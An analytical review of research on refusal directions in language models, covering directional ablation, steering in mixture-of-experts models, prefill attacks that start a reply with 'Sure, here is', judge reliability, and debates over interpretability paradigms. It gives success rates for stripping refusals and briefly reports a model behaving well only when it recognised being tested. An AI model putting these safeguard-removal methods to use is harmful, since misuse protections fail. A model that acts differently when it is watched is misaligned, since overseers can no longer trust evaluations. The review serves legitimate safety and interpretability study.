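| Average over the chain of thought | 88% of refusals disappeared, but only because the output became incoherent |

Enough damage to a model will stop almost any behaviour, so the 88% is not evidence of a refusal direction. A small informal test, *Breaking GPT OSS*, also found the model robust to attacks that use a refusal vector.

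Reblitz-Richardson tried a similar edit on three models that answer without reasoning first, this time by changing the weights of one layer. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Even where one direction is enough, many parts of the network produce it. In OLMo-3, the top attention head accounts for about 12% of what the heads write specifically along the refusal direction, the top ten account for 45%, and the top 67 account for 80%. Ablation works on this model because all these contributions end up along one direction in the residual stream, so a single edit can remove them.

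### Mixture-of-experts models

GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the models in the 2024 study in its architecture. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has one MLP, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σ pₑEₑ(x)

Here x is the token's activation, Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e, and pₑ is the weight the router gives that expert. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and each layer uses four of its experts per token. This design lets a model have many parameters without using them all on every token.

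The one-direction account could plausibly fail on mixture-of-experts models, since two harmful requests may pass through different experts. But all the experts write to the same residual stream, so one direction there could still capture what they have in common.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and two other models. They computed difference-in-means vectors with the 2024 study's code, chose the best layer and token position, and subtracted the vector from every token's activation at that layer. They also forced tokens through one expert at a time to compute a separate vector from each expert's output. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the models answered.

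| Model | System prompt | No steering | Whole-layer vector | One expert's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 10% | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Safety guidelines | 0% | 83% | 28% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | None | 46% | 92% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Safety guidelines | 6% | 77% | 72% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | None | 64% | 90% | 91% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Safety guidelines | 52% | 93% | 75% |

The whole-layer vector worked on all three models, so a mixture-of-experts architecture doesn't by itself prevent one direction from controlling refusal. The vector even worked on GPT-OSS-20B, where Reblitz-Richardson's ablations failed.

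The summary figures make the evidence about single experts look stronger than it is. Marbut and colleagues report that one expert's vector achieved 78% of the whole-layer vector's success on average, or 54% when it had to come from the same layer and token position as the whole-layer vector. These figures include requests that the models answered without steering, so by the same calculation no steering would score 27% on average. On Mixtral, under all three system prompts tested, single-expert vectors from the whole-layer vector's position did no better than no steering.

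Earlier researchers had looked for "safety experts", which the router selects more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Marbut and colleagues found that these experts gave better steering vectors than other experts in only one model, GPT-OSS-20B. Even in that model, the router spreads probability widely, and the four experts it selects for a token hold about 15% of the total, compared with 12.5% for four experts picked at random.

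### Refusal after a prefill

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studies how this gets past refusal, mostly in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The prefill cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

The attack can't change the activations at the prompt's tokens, because a transformer computes each token's activation only from that token and earlier ones. Any signal of harm that the model computed while processing the request is still there. To see where it stops having an effect, Kwon added a harmfulness direction back to the activations during the reply:

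- Adding it over the first half of the reply restored refusal on 42% of harmful requests, about as often as adding it over the whole reply (41%).
- Adding it over the second half restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength.
- Adding it only at the start of the reply restored refusal on 9%.

In a larger comparison, the direction restored 48% of refusals at its best setting, while random vectors restored 14% on average. So the direction affects refusal, but a fair part of its effect may come from disturbing the attack. Copying in the model's internal state from a refusal worked better, restoring 74%, while a random control restored none.

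Kwon then looked for what determines whether the model refuses or complies, and found no single direction or component that does. No direction distinguished refusals from compliance with a score above 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and steering with these directions didn't work. A linear probe using the full activation scored about 0.85. In the Qwen models, the information seems to be spread over several dimensions. In SmolLM2 1.7B, however, one direction was enough.

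These results do not directly contradict the 2024 finding. Leung had removed nearly all of Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusals of ordinary harmful requests by ablating a single direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Kwon investigated why a model under attack refuses one harmful request and answers another. A direction that switches off refusal for nearly every request may not help predict which requests the model will answer under attack.

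Kwon also found evidence that prefills work mainly because language models tend to continue text consistently. In a base model, which had no safety training for the prefill to bypass, blocking attention from the early part of the reply to the prefill reduced the share of harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%.

### Why do the results disagree?

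The failures don't form a general trend. A December 2026 report describes refusal collapsing on four families of open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of the model that resisted ablation in September. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared five pairs of older and newer releases. After direction-based removal, the newer model in each pair kept anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one to 37 points more.

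Model size doesn't explain the pattern well. The 2024 study's method worked on models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs*, a forum post, reports that the best direction for Llama 3.2 1B produced compliance only about 21% of the time, compared with about 91% for a Qwen model. Another version of the post reports about 80% for Llama 3.1 8B using the same steps, so the smaller Llama model was harder to control. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study of 24 open models in which susceptibility depended on the particular model rather than its size. The type of safety training and the architecture were the best predictors.

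Reasoning before the answer is a more plausible cause, because a model can change its decision as it reasons. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by writing part of GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought for it. Given an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in seven cases out of seven. Given an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, it complied in six cases out of ten, and in five when the test was repeated. The model's decision can therefore change after the end of the prompt, where the first of the three directions came from. A model could lose the refusal signal there and still refuse after writing out reasons to do so.

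These samples are small, and the test didn't use ablation, so it doesn't show that reasoning brought refusals back. Marbut and colleagues' vector worked on the same reasoning model, which also weakens the explanation. They subtracted it from generated tokens as well as the prompt, which may have changed the reasoning too.

The two studies of GPT-OSS-20B also used different interventions. Ablation sets the activation's component along a direction to zero, while subtraction can push it below zero. Suppose the component averages 5 on harmful requests and −5 on harmless ones. Ablation moves a typical harmful request to 0, halfway between the two averages, and the model may still refuse. Subtracting the full difference of 10 moves it to −5, the average for harmless requests. This could explain why subtraction succeeded where ablation failed, although neither study reports a direct comparison on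 this model.

OLMo-3 provides direct evidence that the form of the intervention matters. The edit to one layer's weights eliminated its refusals. When Reblitz-Richardson instead ablated a refusal direction from the activations at a single layer, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Five random directions changed none of its decisions. Someone who tried only the second method might conclude that OLMo-3 has no direction whose removal stops refusals.

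Weight edits can also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to refusal. Some models rescale the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which can reintroduce a direction that the edit removed. For example, (0.8, −0.6) has no component along (0.6, 0.8). If the model then doubles the second coordinate, the output becomes (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along that direction. This doesn't explain Reblitz-Richardson's results, because OLMo-3 rescales its outputs this way and lost all its refusals, while Llama 3.1 doesn't and kept about half.

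The choice of layer and prompts probably explains some of the remaining differences. Marbut and colleagues searched across layers and token positions for the vector that worked best, while Reblitz-Richardson reports results for directions from three sources. Prompts can matter a great deal, since Joad and colleagues got very different results from a single dataset. Few studies of new models have searched widely for a direction, and without such a search, a failed ablation is evidence against only the direction that researchers tried, not every direction.

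Results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the answer can depend on these choices. Reblitz-Richardson's edit left about half of the model's refusals in place, while Siu and colleagues got harmful replies to most requests, and Wang, Miehling and colleagues concluded that one dimension was enough to control its refusals. The test prompts and scoring also differed, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model either has a refusal direction or doesn't.

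### How well do automatic judges detect refusal?

Researchers seldom read every reply themselves. They search for stock phrases or have another model judge whether each reply is a refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* quotes figures from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) for how well such methods agree with people: 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for the classifier WildGuard, and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges.

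They are values of Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person and a judge each label 140 of 200 replies as refusals, and they agree on 170 replies, or 85%. By chance, they would both choose "refusal" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of replies and "compliance" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.64. A kappa of 0.37 for keyword matching therefore doesn't mean that keyword matching labels 37% of replies correctly.

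Kappa can be misleading when nearly all items have the same label. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters agreed on whether a reply was coherent 85.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.24. Almost every reply was coherent, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 replies by hand, using 440 unsafe requests and altered versions of them. They kept 4,400 labels for testing the judges:

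| Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.79 |
| Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned as judges | 0.81 |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they learned from 2,640 other labels in the same collection. They might agree less with people on replies to different requests or on the output of altered models.

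The first two rows matter for the 2024 study because it scored its main tests with keyword matching and Llama Guard 2. Their low agreement makes smaller differences between models harder to trust. It doesn't overturn the study's main result, because refusals dropped from nearly all requests to very few, and two quite different scores both fell.

Keyword matching may look worse in Xie and colleagues' data than it is on plain English, because half of their labelled replies were to altered requests, including translated and encrypted ones. Some models answered these with nonsense or repeated the request. The human labellers counted both as refusals because they gave no help, but a search for apologies would miss them. Ablation can produce the same kind of reply. Keyword matching could therefore count the incoherent output from GPT-OSS-20B as a successful attack, even though much of it would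 be refusal by Xie and colleagues' definition.

Newer judges can do much better. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that four judges agreed with human raters at kappas of 0.74 to 0.94. The main judge, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.90 on 97 replies. Yet judges still often disagree with one another about individual replies, even when their totals are similar. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three judges labelled 14%, 17% and 20% of replies as unsafe, but the kappa between any two was only 0.47 to 0.66.

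Scoring alone is unlikely to explain the conflicting results for GPT-OSS-20B. Marbut and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and put incoherent or irrelevant replies in a separate category, so those didn't count towards the 94%. The judge agreed with human raters on 85% of 750 sampled replies. Errors at that rate could change the result by several points, perhaps more, but could hardly account for the difference between 4% and 94%.

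### Training that resists ablation

How developers train a model can also determine whether removing one direction works. If one strong signal is enough to make the model refuse every harmful example in ordinary safety training, the training does little to strengthen other signals that could also cause refusal. An edit that removes the strong signal then removes most refusals.

Developers can make refusal more resistant to ablation by ablating the refusal direction during training while still requiring the model to refuse. The model then has to rebuild the signal after the ablation or use other signals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reviews several such defences. One reduced the success rate of attacks by about 95%. Another, which trained Llama 3 8B against ablation, reduced it from 53% to 10%.

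A different approach is to train a model on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens instead of concentrating it in a short apology. According to the same review, ablation then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in models without this training.

Safety data can also have an effect during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied ablation to versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on different safety-related data. According to the summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the version with the full set of safety measures was the most robust. All the versions had the same number of parameters, so this is evidence that training matters. However, the test used only 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and results from one small model can't establish how much safety pretraining would help a large one.

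This evidence does not establish why GPT-OSS-20B resisted ablation. Its training, its reasoning and how Reblitz-Richardson chose the directions could all have contributed, but no one has varied them one at a time.

A model may resist the standard edit without representing refusal in more dimensions. Later layers can partly compensate for an ablation, as they do for other kinds of damage. In one 7-billion-parameter model that the review describes, adversarial safety training left refusal low-dimensional but moved it to an earlier layer. A researcher who kept using the old layer could easily conclude, wrongly, that refusal had spread across more dimensions.

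## Has the result become an exemplar in Kuhn's sense?

The refusal result seems to be an exemplar for one technique, directional ablation, because people learn the technique from it and model new experiments on it. It is probably not an exemplar for interpretability as a whole, because researchers still disagree about which problems the field should solve and what would count as solving them. None of the sources cited here calls the result an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, so this interpretation is the report's own.

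Kuhn didn't supply a checklist, but his account of exemplars and of how paradigms win followers suggests five tests:

- Newcomers learn the field's methods from the result.
- Researchers solve new problems by treating them as similar to it.
- Rival groups accept it.
- It solved a problem that those groups already considered pressing.
- When it fails, researchers treat the failure as a puzzle to solve with the same methods.

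### What newcomers learn from it

In a review posted under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda writes that for a while the paper was a common answer when he asked people what got them into mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that explains a model's behaviour through its internal workings. He also often meets people who wrongly think the paper introduced steering vectors. Kuhn thought textbooks tend to rewrite a science's history in much the same way, so the mistake is a small sign that the paper has become a standard reference.

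Nanda supervised the study and has an interest in its reputation, but some newcomers' accounts agree with him. They describe learning by working through the experiment themselves, which is how Kuhn thought students learned from exemplars. Leung repeated the experiment partly to learn the method. He concluded that the random-direction control was the most important part of the experiment, and that a direction can be enough to change a behaviour without showing how the model represents it. The post *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs* also began as a replication, done mainly to understand the mechanics. While working through the code, its author noticed that the harmful and harmless prompts were usually about unrelated subjects, and then tested an alternative.

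The result is less prominent in organised teaching, where courses tend to use other examples. Nanda's own reading list from July 2024, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, puts the paper in a bonus section of work he doesn't consider essential. He describes steering there as "more model internals work than mech interp", though he calls the refusal paper one of the more compelling real-world uses of such work. The paper was only a month old then, and by 2025 he was recommending it as the first study to replicate.

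### New problems modelled on it

For Kuhn, learning from an exemplar means learning to see a new problem as similar to one already solved. Huygens, for example, could use Galileo's solution for the pendulum only after he saw a solid swinging body as many small pendulums. Running the same code on another model doesn't involve this kind of learning.

Piras and colleagues come closest to using the result as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. Their self-organising maps include the 2024 method of Arditi and colleagues as the simplest case. With larger maps, Piras and colleagues treat refusal as many small versions of the problem that the 2024 method solved.

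It is harder to tell whether work on other behaviours follows the refusal study or steering in general, because subtracting average activations and adding the resulting vector was already common in 2023. Ablation is more distinctive of the refusal study. In a discussion under the preview, one of the researchers said steering had not worked well for bypassing refusal, and that they hadn't seen ablation used much elsewhere. So a study of emergent misalignment that ablates a direction to see whether bad behaviour stops is better evidence of imitation than a study that only adds a vector.

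The preview itself proposed investigating whether the finding extended to backdoor triggers, which are hidden cues that switch on a trained behaviour, and cited Anthropic research suggesting that it might.

### Acceptance by rival groups

Soon after the preview appeared, Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, passed on a comment from Andy Zou that a section of their paper already showed "exactly this". The two sides disagreed about credit, but neither doubted that changing activations along a direction could stop refusals.

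Hendrycks is also a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability. In a comment under *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, he says he was so sceptical of the subject that he left it out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems. People can therefore accept the refusal result without accepting the research programme that produced it. Such acceptance is useful evidence that the effect is real, but weaker evidence that the result has brought rival schools together.

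Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks people misunderstand how a field leaves the preparadigmatic stage. Another researcher, John Wentworth, had advised people in such a field to put a lot of effort into explaining their frameworks to one another. Kwa replies that, for Kuhn, a paradigm wins by solving problems that its competitors also recognise as acute. He suggests that alignment researchers find out which problems the other schools consider important, then solve them in their own way.

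The refusal result meets this standard less well. One commenter under the preview was disappointed that safety researchers took refusals seriously, arguing that a model that does what its user asks isn't misaligned. A team member replied that the study was mainly interpretability work, meant to test whether insights about a model's internals could be useful on a real task. The team did not strongly claim that refusal was an important safety problem, though this member thought it mattered for preventing misuse. The project's original question, how a circuit produces refusals, remained largely unanswered.

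The study is better seen as progress on another problem, how to tell whether interpretability findings are real. Researchers can easily read too much into their evidence, so several commenters argued that doing something difficult with a real model is a good check. They also thought refusal was harder to cherry-pick than, for example, a feature for Arabic text that someone finds while looking for anything interpretable. One sceptic was unmoved because he didn't think the method was realistically useful, given that fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

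### How researchers treat the failures

Kuhn thought that when a scientist fails to solve a puzzle in normal science, colleagues blame the scientist before they blame the theory. Similarly, when a refusal direction fails, researchers often try different prompts, another layer or several directions before they question the method. Joad and colleagues keep the method but limit what it can explain, presenting their 11 kinds of refusal as a way to reconcile the simplicity of steering with the variety of refusals.

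Piras and colleagues describe the move from single directions to curved regions of activation space as a "paradigm shift". In Kuhn's terms, it looks more like puzzle-solving, because they still subtract the average activation on harmless prompts and ablate the resulting directions.

The failures differ from Kuhn's puzzles because he expected scientists to know roughly what a solution would look like, whereas refusal researchers have not agreed on when to stop searching and conclude that a model has no refusal direction. The two studies of GPT-OSS-20B could therefore reach nearly opposite results without either being clearly wrong.

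### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025) that the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought and learning through networks of simple units. The field inherited the idea that networks represent things, often across many units at once. Its methods are also similar. Neuroscientists burned, cooled or stimulated parts of the brain to see what changed, much as interpretability researchers now ablate parts of a model. The two fields also have similar standards for a good result. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one for Donald Trump.

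Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two smaller ones, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that deep networks contained interpretable structure. Neurons that responded to several unrelated things became the main anomaly. The second wave began in 2022, when researchers adopted superposition as the explanation for these neurons and soon turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features.

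Sharkey thinks the second wave is now in crisis. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature and can't say where a feature with several dimensions begins and ends. Larger autoencoders split single features from smaller ones into several, and results on practical tasks are mixed. His team is working on a possible successor that breaks a model's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. He says it is too early to call these ideas a third wave.

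Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* similarly describes researchers as "confused and miserable" by 2024–2025. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. But Sharkey acknowledges that the second wave still has committed supporters and is producing good work.

Sharkey's history mentions neither steering nor the refusal study. The study fits the paradigm he describes as inherited well, because ablating a direction is a more precise version of damaging part of a brain. It doesn't use autoencoders, so it avoids their problems, but it still faces the difficulty of defining a feature. The dispute over concept cones is partly about whether a region of directions is one feature or several. If Sharkey is right, the refusal result can't have founded a paradigm, because it is a late success within one that already existed.

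In a comment, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's case for the new approach, to show that much the same argument would support what researchers already do. He also asked whether the label "preparadigmatic" makes any practical difference, and Sharkey wasn't sure that it did. Sharkey also accepts that the field could reasonably count as preparadigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience.

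Daniel Tan, who led the 2024 study that found anti-steerable inputs, argued in July 2024 that the field lacks good paradigms. He wants a paradigm to have strong evidence, apply widely and give later researchers something to build on. The mathematical account of transformers by Elhage and colleagues did best on these criteria, but he thinks it works at too low a level. He compares it to a complete description of an organism's chemistry, from which a biologist couldn't learn whether the organism has goals.

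Tan gave the linear representation hypothesis 2 out of 5 for both generality and value to later work. His main complaint is that it seldom predicts anything. If researchers look for a direction and don't find one, the dataset may be poor, the model may be a bad choice, or the concept may not be linear. Any of these could explain the failed ablations on GPT-OSS-20B. Kuhn considers it normal for scientists to blame the search before the theory, but Tan sees it as a reason to doubt that the theory is a good paradigm.

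Tan credits the field's basic ideas with making steering vectors possible, and he asks for more "killer applications". The refusal result would count as one, but an application can succeed while the theory behind it remains vague.

The commenter TsviBT accepts Sharkey's point that a poor paradigm is still a paradigm, but wants a word for fields that have no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. TsviBT later suggested "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Tan replied that "lacks good paradigms" already covers this. They seem to agree about the state of the field and disagree mostly about what to call it.

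*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) is more optimistic. It describes a field that "has begun to congeal", with survey papers, a workshop at a major conference, and methods and problems that many members share. According to the paper, a field doesn't strictly need general laws to have normal science, though fields that look for them have tended to progress faster. "Every chat model has a refusal direction" could have been a modest law of this kind, but although it holds for many models, nobody can yet predict which ones will be exceptions.

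### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a safety goal, then finds a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting and steering, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

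The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misaligned behaviour. But the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The vector might also have contained something related to misalignment and caused the bad behaviour itself. The DeepMind team doubts this but says researchers should check for it.

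Experience with autoencoders also influenced the team. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, and now thinks it would have learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

Leo Gao argues the opposite in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He still wants to understand fully how networks work, partly because understanding a mechanism can help when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour. He points to progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce what a model does. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something.

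A more direct criticism, from a forum post, is that pragmatic work is judged on both understanding and changing behaviour. Simple methods that ignore a model's internals compete only on changing behaviour, so interpretability research has to beat them there while also doing the extra work of looking inside. The critic expects projects that improve understanding without improving a metric to disappear. The DeepMind team answers this kind of worry by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. It gives the refusal study as one example. If a single direction mediates refusal, ablating it should make the model comply.

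Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued about a related question in the comments. Ngo thinks that asking how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their work would change the world. Shah thinks most progress comes from more incremental work. The refusal study partly supports both views. It was a small technical step that used existing methods, but Nanda, who supervised it, had thought it was common knowledge that most concepts correspond to single directions and didn't expect the study to matter much.

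The way the result came about supports the pragmatists. The researchers learned little from a detailed search for a circuit, switched to a simpler method and checked it against a behaviour that anyone could recognise. Arditi and colleagues present their paper as an example of understanding leading to control, but their understanding was quite limited, since they didn't know what the direction represented.

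Later research gives more support to Gao. Refusal rates alone couldn't show whether a direction represented harmfulness or refusal, so Zhao and colleagues had to design another test. Researchers still can't predict which models will resist ablation, and a better account of the mechanism might help them do so.

After researchers learned to control refusal, many went on to study what they were controlling. The refusal literature therefore doesn't support the fear that a successful intervention always stops researchers from trying to understand it. But refusal is easy to study and attracted unusual attention, so the critic could still be right about less popular behaviours.

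### Doubts about using Kuhn

Kuhn's scheme may be a poor guide here. One forum commenter objects that it isn't universally accepted and has no clear empirical support beyond the case studies in Kuhn's book. The commenter would be persuaded only if someone defined terms such as "paradigm" and "normal science" measurably and tested them on data from the 1960s onward. Nobody has proposed such measures for interpretability, and the five tests above also depend on judgement.

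The same commenter points out that Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences that seek discoveries, while AI safety aims to build something. Safety researchers largely agree on the goal but disagree about how to reach it. Their theories may also end up more like those of biology than those of physics, with fewer simple laws. The commenter still thinks Kuhn applies better to interpretability than to the rest of alignment, because interpretability researchers already have working systems to study.

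The stages can also be hard to tell apart. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025), which criticises computer scientists' borrowing of the term, stresses that Kuhn expected one paradigm to dominate a mature science. It quotes him on the "frequent and deep debates" over methods, problems and standards that come before this. The argument about pragmatic interpretability is such a debate. But Kuhn thought these debates also returned during a crisis, so the argument is consistent with both Sharkey's view and the view he rejects.

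These objections mostly concern paradigms in the broad sense. It is easier to check whether people learn from a solved problem and imitate it, and they can do so at any stage of a field's development.

### An exemplar or a popular demonstration?

A demonstration convinces people that something is possible, while an exemplar also teaches them how to solve other problems. Nanda's explanation for the paper's success fits a demonstration. He thinks it caught people's imagination because it was a short, hard-to-fake example of interpretability doing something real, and because many readers hadn't met the idea that concepts are often single directions. He adds that the paper "accidentally" got some of the credit for this broader idea.

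Researchers may also learn little about other behaviours from refusal, because few are as easy to score or steer. Someone who has studied only refusal might expect the next problem to be much easier than it is.

The best evidence that the result is more than a demonstration is that its critics use the same tests. Wollschläger and colleagues reject the idea of a single direction, but they still judge directions by adding and ablating them, as do Wang, Miehling and colleagues. The 2024 study therefore gave later researchers a way to judge one another's claims, which is part of what an exemplar does.

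An exemplar can be wrong about some things. Kuhn counted Ptolemy's astronomy among the achievements that had once guided a science, though later astronomers replaced it. The refusal result could therefore still be an exemplar even though a single direction fails on some models. An exemplar can also belong to a group smaller than a whole discipline. Kuhn thought some scientific communities had only about a hundred members, and researchers who study steering and refusal could be one of these.

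The case that the result is a wider exemplar would be stronger if researchers used the same approach to settle a question about another behaviour, such as deception, that both the pragmatic and the ambitious camps already wanted answered.
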